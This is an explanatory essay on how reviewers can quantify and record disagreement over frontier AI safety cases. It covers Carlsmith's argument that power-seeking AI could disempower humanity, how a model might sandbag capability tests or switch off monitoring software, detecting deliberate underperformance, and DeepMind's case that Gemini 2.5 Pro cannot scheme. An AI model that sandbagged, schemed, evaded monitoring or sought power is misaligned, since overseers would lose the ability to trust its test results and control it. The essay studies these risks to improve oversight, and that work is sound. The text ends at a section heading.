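Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the gap becomes a sum as well. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the developer's figures and r₁, r₂ and r₃ the reviewer's, then

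log(developer's total ÷ reviewer's total) = log(d₁/r₁) + log(d₂/r₂) + log(d₃/r₃).

| Step | Developer | Reviewer | Natural log of the ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitoring runs at all hours | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.041 | 11% |
| It flags every unapproved change, if it runs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0% |
| Staff block every flagged change, if the other two steps hold | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.326 | 89% |
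| All three | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.367 | 100% |

About 89 per cent of the disagreement is about whether staff respond in time, so the two sides can examine the weekend rota instead of arguing about the monitoring software.

Logarithms give a single answer for how much each premise contributes to the drop in the total. Replacing the developer's figures with the reviewer's one at a time gives answers that depend on the order of replacement. The staff step accounts for 91 per cent of the drop if it changes first and 87 per cent if it changes last.

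If the reviewer is more confident than the developer about some step, that step's share is negative and another share can exceed 100 per cent. The calculation can't show who is right, and it assumes that both sides accept the same chain of steps. If a reviewer thinks the chain leaves something out, that objection will not appear in any row of the table.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drafted *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The report argues that AI systems might seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Although it argues for danger rather than safety, its structure lets readers compare their doubts about each premise. The argument has six premises, and Carlsmith gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

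| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their strategic situation | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
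| Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with very damaging results | 65% |
| This will grow until it permanently disempowers all of humanity | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith also tried low and high estimates for the premises, and the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent because moderate differences at each step multiply together.

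Open Philanthropy then asked reviewers, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, for rough probabilities even on claims it admitted were imprecisely defined, because it preferred them to words such as "plausible" or "unlikely". Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published reviews by philosophers, AI researchers and a software engineer, among others, with a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. The page now lists twelve reviews. The forecasting company Good Judgment later gave a similar survey to 21 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. One reader said the format made it easy to see which questions had led reviewers to different conclusions.

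Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, tried to pinpoint where he and Carlsmith differed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought that figure was much too low. He objected partly to the form of Carlsmith's argument, which listed things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. Soares thought it might be more natural to consider the many separate ways one could happen. Another reviewer had a similar worry, that Carlsmith considered how humanity might avoid catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely.

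These objections show a limit of the logarithmic method, which can compare two people's answers about the six premises but can't measure a dispute over whether those are the right six. Carlsmith's table could record both kinds of disagreement only because it included written objections beside the probabilities.

According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of Carlsmith's report, he raised his overall estimate a year later to more than 10 per cent. The new total alone does not show which premises he had revised. Raising the third premise from 40 to 80 per cent would double the original estimate, but so would raising the first five premises to roughly 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent. A critic would know to dispute the third premise in the first case, but would have no obvious place to start in the second because all five changes are small.

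### Does multiplying many stages bias the answer?

Some critics call Carlsmith's approach an instance of the "multiple-stage fallacy". An author who divides an event into many stages, and gives each a cautious probability, can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 80 per cent each give the whole event a probability of only 11 per cent. People may be reluctant to put any stage close to certainty. They may also forget to estimate each stage as if the earlier ones had happened, which would often make their estimate higher. The event may also happen by a route that skips one of the stages.

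A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the online post that presented Carlsmith's draft, objected that a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe means 95 per cent confidence that there will be none, which seemed to the commenter an awful lot. Carlsmith had said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his premises, but this did not satisfy the commenter.

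Carlsmith accepted that the worry was real, but replied that refusing to divide a claim has its own danger, because it can hide how many things must be true for the claim to hold. He had also restated the argument with fewer premises, including a version with three, and again reached about 5 per cent. He did not think this did much to remove the bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A better check would be to give the three-premise version to people who have never seen the six-premise one.

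Adding premises to a safety case lowers the estimated safety, because they must all hold for the system to be safe, whereas adding stages to Carlsmith's argument lowered the estimated risk, because they all had to occur for disaster to follow. A hostile reviewer could make a system look less safe by demanding that the developer divide every claim into ten, and a developer could make it look safer by describing an accident as a long series of unlikely failures. Each side should therefore be free to propose its own division, and a large difference between the two totals is a reason to examine the divisions before the numbers.

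### Putting a figure on a whole safety case

Several engineers have tried to calculate a reader's overall confidence in a safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this for part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They expanded the template into an argument that a company would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. Monitoring would detect the attack within one day, the company would revise its safety case within the next five, and it would withdraw the model within one more. Each of these three claims needed one probability for its evidence and another for a side-claim. A seventh probability was needed for a further side-claim, that the three stages would follow one another without delay.

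Barrett and colleagues combined the probabilities of the seven components in two ways, by multiplying them and by adding the doubts (Adams's bound). They assumed 60, 90 and 80 per cent confidence in the three claims given their evidence, along with figures for the side-claims. Multiplying gave about 20 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim, and adding the doubts gave zero. To reach 95 per cent by either method, a reader equally sure of all seven components would have to be about 99.3 per cent sure of each. The researchers thought this extremely difficult to achieve for any component, and the fragment is a small part of a full safety case.

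The inputs were invented for illustration, so the 20 per cent figure is not evidence about any real company. The 99.3 per cent requirement comes from relying on seven premises at once, so it applies to any argument of that form, whatever the inputs.

The method came from Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both give very low figures for large arguments and largely ignore how the claims relate to one another. They now choose the formula to suit that relationship. They multiply the doubts instead of the confidences when two kinds of evidence independently address the same worry, and take a weighted average when claims cover separate conditions. They still multiply the confidences when each step depends on the one before, which they say is exactly right for the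 seven-day argument.

The formula for combining confidence in separate claims can matter more than the confidence assigned to each one. For three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate an overall confidence of 0.55 if they add the doubts and 0.997 if they treat the claims as independent lines of evidence for the same conclusion. Two readers who agree on every premise could therefore reach very different totals because they disagree about how the claims fit together. A safety case that gives an overall confidence should also state which formula produced it and why that formula was used.

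### Implausible results

Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve earlier methods of this kind in a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They altered the examples that the methods' inventors had published to see whether the results still made sense. Nine of the twelve methods gave implausible results. The other three had no published example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce or usefully alter.

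One of Graydon and Holloway's altered arguments covered 21 hazards. When they changed the evidence that engineers had eliminated one hazard from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the good results for the other 20 concealed the bad one. The score for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score fell to 0.08, and the method rated the argument unacceptable.

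Another method calculated 89 per cent confidence that the system was safe, given 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Lowering confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent reduced the result only to 86 per cent, though nobody who thought the list almost certainly incomplete would be that sure the system was safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids these results because they check the logic first. A reader who had almost no confidence in the hazard list would reject the argument before calculating anything. This answers the extreme examples well, but it is less helpful for premises that a reader finds just credible enough to accept. It also does not address the study's broader complaint about evidence. Graydon and Holloway found no convincing demonstration that any method gives trustworthy results when working engineers use it, and they suggested three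 tests. Different people applying a method to the same argument should get similar answers, different reasonable arguments about the same system should score alike, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents.

The first test, reproducibility, is the easiest to pass and proves the least. Barrett and colleagues propose making estimates more reproducible by using language models to simulate a panel of experts. But Graydon and Holloway observe that a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable and still useless.

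Practitioners are mostly sceptical too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the qualitative information in a safety case to single numbers.

### What the numbers are good for

These criticisms are strongest against using a calculated total to decide whether to deploy a system. They are much weaker against comparing one part of an argument with another, because errors in the absolute figures matter less there.

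Barrett and colleagues use probabilities to decide which doubts to investigate first. Two of the doubts in their seven-day argument are whether monitoring would detect an attack in time and whether staff would follow the emergency procedure under pressure. They suppose that answering the first doubt would raise confidence in the monitoring claim from 0.6 to 0.85, and that answering the second would raise confidence in the staff claim from 0.8 to 0.9. Because overall confidence is calculated by multiplying the confidence in each claim, the first answer would raise it by 42 per cent of its present value and the second by 12.5 per cent. If both investigations cost the same, the company should start with monitoring, and this would remain true even if the estimates contained fairly large errors.

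The probability a reader assigns to a claim doesn't measure how strongly the evidence supports it. A reader who is 95 per cent sure that a model lacks some ability may have been 94 per cent sure before seeing the tests, in which case the tests added little. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case assessed how much support its tests provided, and found that they gave only weak support to the stronger claims about the model's lack of stealth and situational awareness (its knowledge of its own circumstances).

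Numbers can also stop a developer from presenting the risk its argument predicts as the whole risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that includes the chance that the argument is wrong:

total risk = p × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − p) × (risk if it is wrong),

where p is the reader's confidence in the argument. Suppose the company argues that the yearly chance of serious harm is one in a million. A reviewer is 95 per cent sure that the argument is right, and thinks the chance would be one in a thousand if it were wrong. The total is about one in 20,000, some fifty times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent doubt. If the company improved its system until the argument supported one in ten million, the reviewer's total would barely move. Halving the doubt about the argument would almost halve it.

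## Reporting test results so that the weak link shows

M failed to switch off the monitoring software in 200 trials, and the company concludes in its safety case that M cannot do so in daily use. Critics could object to this step in several ways, and the figure of 200 does not help anyone tell those objections apart.

### Three links between a test and a safety claim

The conclusion follows only if the test stands for the ability in question, the result is solid, and the result carries over to real use. The company can write each of these as a separate claim about M:

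- **The test stands for the ability.** Anything that could switch off the monitoring on the company's network could also switch it off on the copy that the testers used.
- **The result is solid.** M failed because it could not do the task, and not because of bad luck, poor prompts, a faulty set-up or deliberate underperformance.
- **The result carries over.** In daily use, M has no more time, information or help than it had in the trials.

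A critic who objects that the trials lasted only thirty minutes rejects the claim that the result carries over. A critic who suspects sandbagging rejects the claim that the result is solid. Each can accept the other two claims.

Published results have raised doubts about all three links. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave the model's score on 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers could not tell whether the questions called for isolated facts or for reasoning and planning. Readers would have needed to see a sample question to judge which ability the score measured.

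OpenAI's results for its o3 model show that a correctly counted score can still mislead. On a test of virology laboratory troubleshooting, o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. As Reed and colleagues suggest, the easier version may have reached its ceiling, so the equal scores were poor evidence that o3 was no more capable.

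In its February 2026 Risk Report, which makes a case for how large the risks from its models are, Anthropic wrote that its models did well on concrete tests, but that it was hard to translate this into how much they would help an attacker over a project lasting months. It was unsure how skilled attackers would be, and experts disagreed about the importance of practical know-how that people learn only by doing. These are doubts about whether the test results carry over to a real attack. Anthropic added that it had to test models on safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, which raises doubt about whether the tests measure the ability they are meant to measure.

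### How far a failed test should move a sceptic

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. For M's trials, it is

likelihood ratio = P(200 failures, if M lacks the ability) ÷ P(200 failures, if M has it).

A reader multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get their new odds. A ratio of 1 means the result should not change anyone's mind.

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, start with a 20 per cent probability that M can switch off the monitoring (odds of 4 to 1 against). They agree that M failed all 200 trials and that it was bound to if it lacks the ability. If M has the ability, they think it would have failed every trial only if it was sandbagging or the testers did a poor job of drawing out its full ability (elicitation). Ana puts the chance of this at 5 per cent, and Ben puts it at 40 per cent.

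| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 200 failures if M lacks the ability | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of 200 failures if M has the ability | 5% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 20 | 2.5 |
| Odds against the ability before the trials | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Odds against the ability after the trials | 80 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Probability that M has the ability after the trials | 1.2% | 9.1% |

If the company's rule is to approve the use only when this probability is below 5 per cent, Ana will approve it and Ben will not. They disagree only about how likely the trials would have been to miss the ability if M had it. They agree about the trial logs, the number of trials and their starting point. The company can help them find the disagreement by asking every reviewer to estimate this likelihood. Asking how likely M was to sandbag is less precise, because M could hide the ability only if it had it.

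Running more trials would strengthen the evidence only slightly for Ben. Suppose that M, if it has the ability and is trying, succeeds in one trial out of ten. It would then fail 20 trials in a row about 12 per cent of the time, but would almost never fail 200 in a row. Going from 20 trials to 200 raises Ana's likelihood ratio from about 6 to 20. Ben's rises only from 2.1 to 2.5, because a model that is hiding an ability can fail 200 trials as easily as 20.

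Ben needs evidence about whether M was trying. Anthropic looked for such evidence when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. A researcher then reviewed the flagged transcripts.

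Suppose the company runs a similar check on M and finds nothing. If Ben's 40 per cent reflects only a worry about sandbagging, and he thinks the check would catch it three times out of four without raising false alarms, the chance that M would escape both the trials and the check if it had the ability is 10 per cent. His likelihood ratio rises to 10, and the probability he gives to M having the ability falls to 2.4 per cent, which is low enough to approve the use. If Ben is worried about poor prompts instead, a check for deliberate failure should hardly change his estimate, and the company would do better to let outside specialists try to draw out the ability.

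Ana and Ben may both be reasonable, since nobody yet has a dependable way to detect sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) calls the available methods underdeveloped and examines one that psychologists use to identify people faking an impairment. Someone who knows none of the answers to a multiple-choice test should score near chance, so a much lower score suggests they know the right answers and are avoiding them. But small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the correct answers, so a normal-looking score does not rule out sandbagging.

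### What a report has to contain

Reviewers can make this kind of calculation only if the developer reports more than a score. For M's trials, the developer should report seven things.

| What to report | Example for M | Objection that a critic could then make |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed beforehand | Before testing, the company recorded that a single success would count as having the ability. | The threshold is too lenient, or the company changed it later. |
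| Result that would have changed the conclusion | One success, or signs that M had recognised the trials, would have blocked approval. | No likely result would have blocked approval. |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers spent three weeks improving M's prompts and tools. | M would do better with the tools that staff use every day. |
| Sample size | 200 trials on four network set-ups | Fifty trials per set-up could miss a rare success. |
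| Human baseline | Eight of ten engineers switched the software off within thirty minutes. | The engineers had manuals and M did not. |
| Raw counts | 0 successes, 200 failures and 6 trials left out after crashes | The six crashes may have been M's closest attempts. |
| Sample transcripts | Five chosen at random, plus the attempt that came closest | M gave up after two minutes in three of the five. |

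The human baseline matters because a test can be too hard to be informative. If no engineer could switch off the software in thirty minutes either, M's failure would be weak evidence about what M could do in a day.

A threshold is useful only if the result compared with it has a margin of error. In a trial reported by Anthropic, people who used Claude Opus 4 for a planning task involving biological weapons scored 63 per cent, plus or minus 13 points, while people with only the internet scored 25 per cent. The first group's score was 2.53 times as high, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. But a ratio of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 per cent, well within the margin. A critic could accept all these figures and still deny that they show the model is below the threshold. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to the model anyway.

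Reporting raw counts lets critics redo the calculation with their own assumptions. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) gives an example in which a researcher and a critic get different results from the same counts. The counts are 20.67 times as probable under the researcher's hypothesis as under its rival if the researcher gives equal weight to each value the rival allows, but only 2.73 times as probable if the critic chooses the value that favours the rival. Anyone with the counts can check both figures by hand.

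### Reporting standards and how reports score

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is the most detailed published standard for this kind of reporting. It covers tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons, and sets out 28 criteria written after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Developers may withhold hazardous details if they share them with an independent body that vouches for those details in the report.

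STREAM includes most of the items in the table above, but with a sample question and answer instead of transcripts, and summary scores with margins of error instead of raw counts. It also covers how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

McCaslin and colleagues provide sample wording for each criterion, using invented results. In one example, the developer records in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of science graduates without specialist training, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping in a laboratory. In another example, before testing, the developer tells two government institutes that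 it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five listed results occur.

A third example, with invented figures, shows how much elicitation can matter. A model averages 47.3 per cent under standard conditions and 52.6 per cent with better scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and work through a task in steps. With better scaffolding, more computing resources and the best of five attempts, it reaches 63.7 per cent. Experts average 62 per cent, so whether the model outscores them depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities. A developer who reported only the first figure would conceal that dependence.

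Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were more detailed than most. For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Sixteen of 23 criteria were at least partly met by one company or another, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another.

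The companies did worst on the items that a hostile reviewer most needs. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but Reed and colleagues wanted developers to explain how results on several tests would combine to change the overall finding. They thought that even an indicative set of results, published in advance, would help, and did not insist on binding rules because developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

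These scores are now dated, and later assessments are mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for strong elicitation but urges it to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in this 2026 system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. The results depended on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public could not use. The analysis found similar problems at OpenAI and Google.

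A high score on a reporting standard does not mean the tests were good. McCaslin and colleagues say that a developer could follow STREAM while reporting highly flawed tests, as long as readers have enough information to notice the flaws. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer scheme for putting published language model results into one format, gives the same warning about its completeness scores. This limitation matters less to a hostile reviewer, because a bad test is easy to criticise when it is fully reported.

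### A staff survey with too few answers to choose from

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in March and April 2026. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

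The key question for staff was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest probability they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1 per cent would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45 per cent, so even a unanimous answer could not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option below 1 per cent or letting people write in any figure.

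The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening lines that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level that calls for stronger safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered these problems minor. It was more concerned that people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work, as it had found in earlier experiments with software developers.

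Five of the 16 staff at first chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the 11 whose answers implied less risk, and reported that the five had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

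METR had two further objections that did not depend on the quality of the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing for this. It also considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. A reader who saw only that METR agreed would have missed that the survey gave little support to the conclusion. This matters for later models that haven't yet had months of public use.

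In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that in August 2026 it still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence than before, because the models had become too capable for its most concrete tests and it saw early signs that research might be speeding up.

### Three chemists and a million tokens

In the same system card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Outside reviewers examined the public evidence in September 2026. They agreed that the finding was probably right but, like METR, criticised the evidence.

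Their main concern was that the finding depended on the subjective judgements of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. Only three assessed the model's help with chemistry. Anthropic reports that two rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. With so few ratings, a reader cannot tell whether the zero was due to the model, the scenario or how that expert used the model.

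Anthropic also reports that no expert has yet given any of its models the top rating, which means help comparable to that of a world-leading expert. How reassuring this is depends on the size of the panel. If a quarter of suitable experts would give Mythos 5.1 the top rating, a randomly chosen panel of three would contain no such expert 42 per cent of the time. A panel of nine would contain none about 8 per cent of the time.

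Anthropic itself raises a further doubt about the ratings. The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version showed the model's weaknesses more strongly than the final one. Since the finding rests on those weaknesses, the experts may have underestimated Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

The outside reviewers also disputed a comparison between Mythos 5.1 and 57 skilled people on a task in modelling and designing biological sequences. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens, the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, because a million tokens cost about $50 at Anthropic's prices for a closely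 related model, while researchers in the field earn about $150 to $250 an hour. Over two to three hours, those figures alone imply a ratio of 6 to 15, so the reviewers should also show how they reached their estimate.

Anthropic did test the model with a larger budget, which the reviewers do not mention. In this version of the task, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and its results improved on every measure. But because Anthropic changed the time, the tokens and the background material together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the extra time and tokens. The reviewers had asked for scores at a range of computing budgets, which would show this.

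It is less clear whether a larger budget would have changed Anthropic's finding. Mythos 5.1 had already beaten at least three-quarters of the human participants on the measures for which Anthropic had set benchmarks, and a larger budget could only make it look more capable. Anthropic calls such automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and based its finding on weaknesses that experts saw, such as a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement, rather than on a poor result in this task. A critic who wants to overturn the finding would therefore do better to ask which expert ratings would have reversed it, and how many experts would have had to give them.

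## How outside reviewers record objections claim by claim

A reviewer who finds a weakness in a safety case has to record it so that the developer can answer it and other readers can follow it. Safety engineers do this with defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt part of an argument, each attached to the claim, step or item of evidence in doubt. Reviewers usually write defeaters themselves, although some researchers have had language models draft them.

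### From doubt to decision

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the support for a claim does not establish it, though the claim may still be true. In Pollock's example of an undercutting defeater, someone believes an object is red because it looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. The light removes their reason for thinking the object is red, but it is not evidence that the object is some other colour.

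Critics of the company's safety case for M raised both rebutting and undercutting objections. They rebutted the claim that staff block every flagged change by citing a Sunday when staff took three hours to answer an alarm. They also suspected that M had recognised the trials as tests, which undercuts the inference from M's 200 failures to "M cannot do it".

The answer the company needs to give depends on the type of defeater. It can answer a rebutting defeater by showing that the contrary evidence is mistaken; otherwise it must change the claim. It can answer an undercutting defeater by repairing the support or finding a different kind of support. For example, running another 200 trials would not address the suspicion that M recognised the first 200.

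Someone then investigates the defeater, which is itself a claim that others can doubt. If the company replies that a second model checked the transcripts for signs of deliberate failure, the reviewer may ask whether that model would have noticed any. The investigation ends when the company answers the defeater, upholds it, or accepts it as a residual doubt. The company's log might look like this:

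| Defeater | Target | Kind | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The testers used the previous version of the monitoring software. | Report on the 60 planted changes | Undercutting | The current version also flagged all 60. | Answered |
| Staff took three hours to answer an alarm one Sunday. | Claim that staff block every flagged change | Rebutting | The logs confirm it. | Upheld. The company adds an automatic block and rewrites the claim. |
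| M may have recognised the trials and failed on purpose. | Side-claim that M would have switched the monitoring off in a trial if it could | Undercutting | A transcript check found no sign of this but would miss about one case in four. | Residual doubt. The head of security accepts it until 31 August, because an alarm that M cannot reach sounds if the monitoring stops. |

Someone needs to accept each residual doubt and give a reason for accepting it. Otherwise, it is just an unanswered objection. The company should also keep answered defeaters in the log, because if it updates the monitoring software again, the first defeater in the table will apply again, and reviewers can look up which test to repeat.

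### Methods built on doubt

In the 2010s John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed eliminative argumentation, which builds an argument mainly from defeaters, or reasons to doubt it. An author starts with a claim and lists how it could be false, how its evidence could be wrong and how each inference could fail. Confidence in the claim grows as the author eliminates these doubts. For example, someone who claims that a lamp will light when they press the switch might worry that the bulb is dead, the power is off or the switch is disconnected. If they find that the bulb and the power work, they have eliminated two of the three doubts.

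That count is a poor measure of safety because it weights every doubt equally and depends on who wrote the list. An author could add ten trivial doubts, dismiss them all and raise the count from two out of three to twelve out of thirteen without touching the switch. The list is more useful for showing which doubts are still open.

The 2021 edition of the Goal Structuring Notation standard includes a "dialectic" extension for drawing an opponent's argument, which the notation originally had no symbol for. A reviewer can draw a goal or an item of evidence that challenges part of the developer's diagram, and can mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. To draw an undercutting defeater, the reviewer can point the challenge at the arrow between two elements. The reviewer can support a challenge with further goals and evidence, and the developer can challenge it in return. Both sides'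 arguments appear in one diagram, which soon becomes hard to read if there are many challenges.

A reviewer can also gather related objections into a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. This helps when several doubts are tolerable one at a time but serious together. A counter-case has its own claims and evidence, so the developer can say exactly which part they reject.

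### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The conclusion is that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when DeepMind used it internally. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, sets out the argument and attacks it. In outline, the argument runs:

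- Top-level claim: The model could not cause severe harm in this deployment, even if it were misaligned.
  - Claim: To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
    - Claim: It would need the stealth, because ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm and will constrain an AI at least as much. (Evidence: "threat modelling and examples".)
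    - Claim: It would need the awareness. (Evidence: expert consensus.)
  - Claim: The model lacks the stealth or lacks the awareness.
    - Claim: It lacks the stealth. (Evidence: five tests, with human scores for comparison.)
    - Claim: It lacks the awareness. (Evidence: eleven tests.)

The claim about stealth comes from a comparison with employees. DeepMind argued that companies have historically supervised their staff well enough to prevent sabotage by all but the most skilled people. To commit sabotage under similar supervision, an AI would therefore have to be as good at evading it as those people.

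If severe harm requires stealth and the model has none, then the model can't cause severe harm, whatever it knows about its situation. The same reasoning applies separately to situational awareness, so a critic has to defeat both arguments.

The reviewers commended DeepMind for presenting its argument clearly and releasing its tests. They found the safety case more explicit about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its own defeaters than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model, and it gave them something definite to inspect.

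### What the outside reviewers did

Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each first read the safety case alone and wrote down initial doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other. Later, two of them each took one branch, examined every element in it and criticised the other's findings.

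The reviewers labelled each defeater with the number of the element it attacks, so D1.1-2 is the second defeater against claim C1.1. They also proposed remedies for many of the defeaters, such as narrowing a claim or testing the whole system instead of the model alone. DeepMind had already raised ten of the 20 or so defeaters. It called its own defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind could not treat these defeaters as residual doubts because it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

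Many of the problems began with undefined terms. DeepMind did not say precisely what it meant by "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". In another paper it had described severe harms as those that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society, so the reviewers had to set their own, a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

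The top-level claim was also broader than the rest of the paper, which dealt only with harm through scheming. DeepMind explained what it meant by this claim before the review began, and later had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers understood the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was only research, it did not need to meet some of the requirements they faulted it for missing, such as a formal list of hazards.

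### The premise about human oversight

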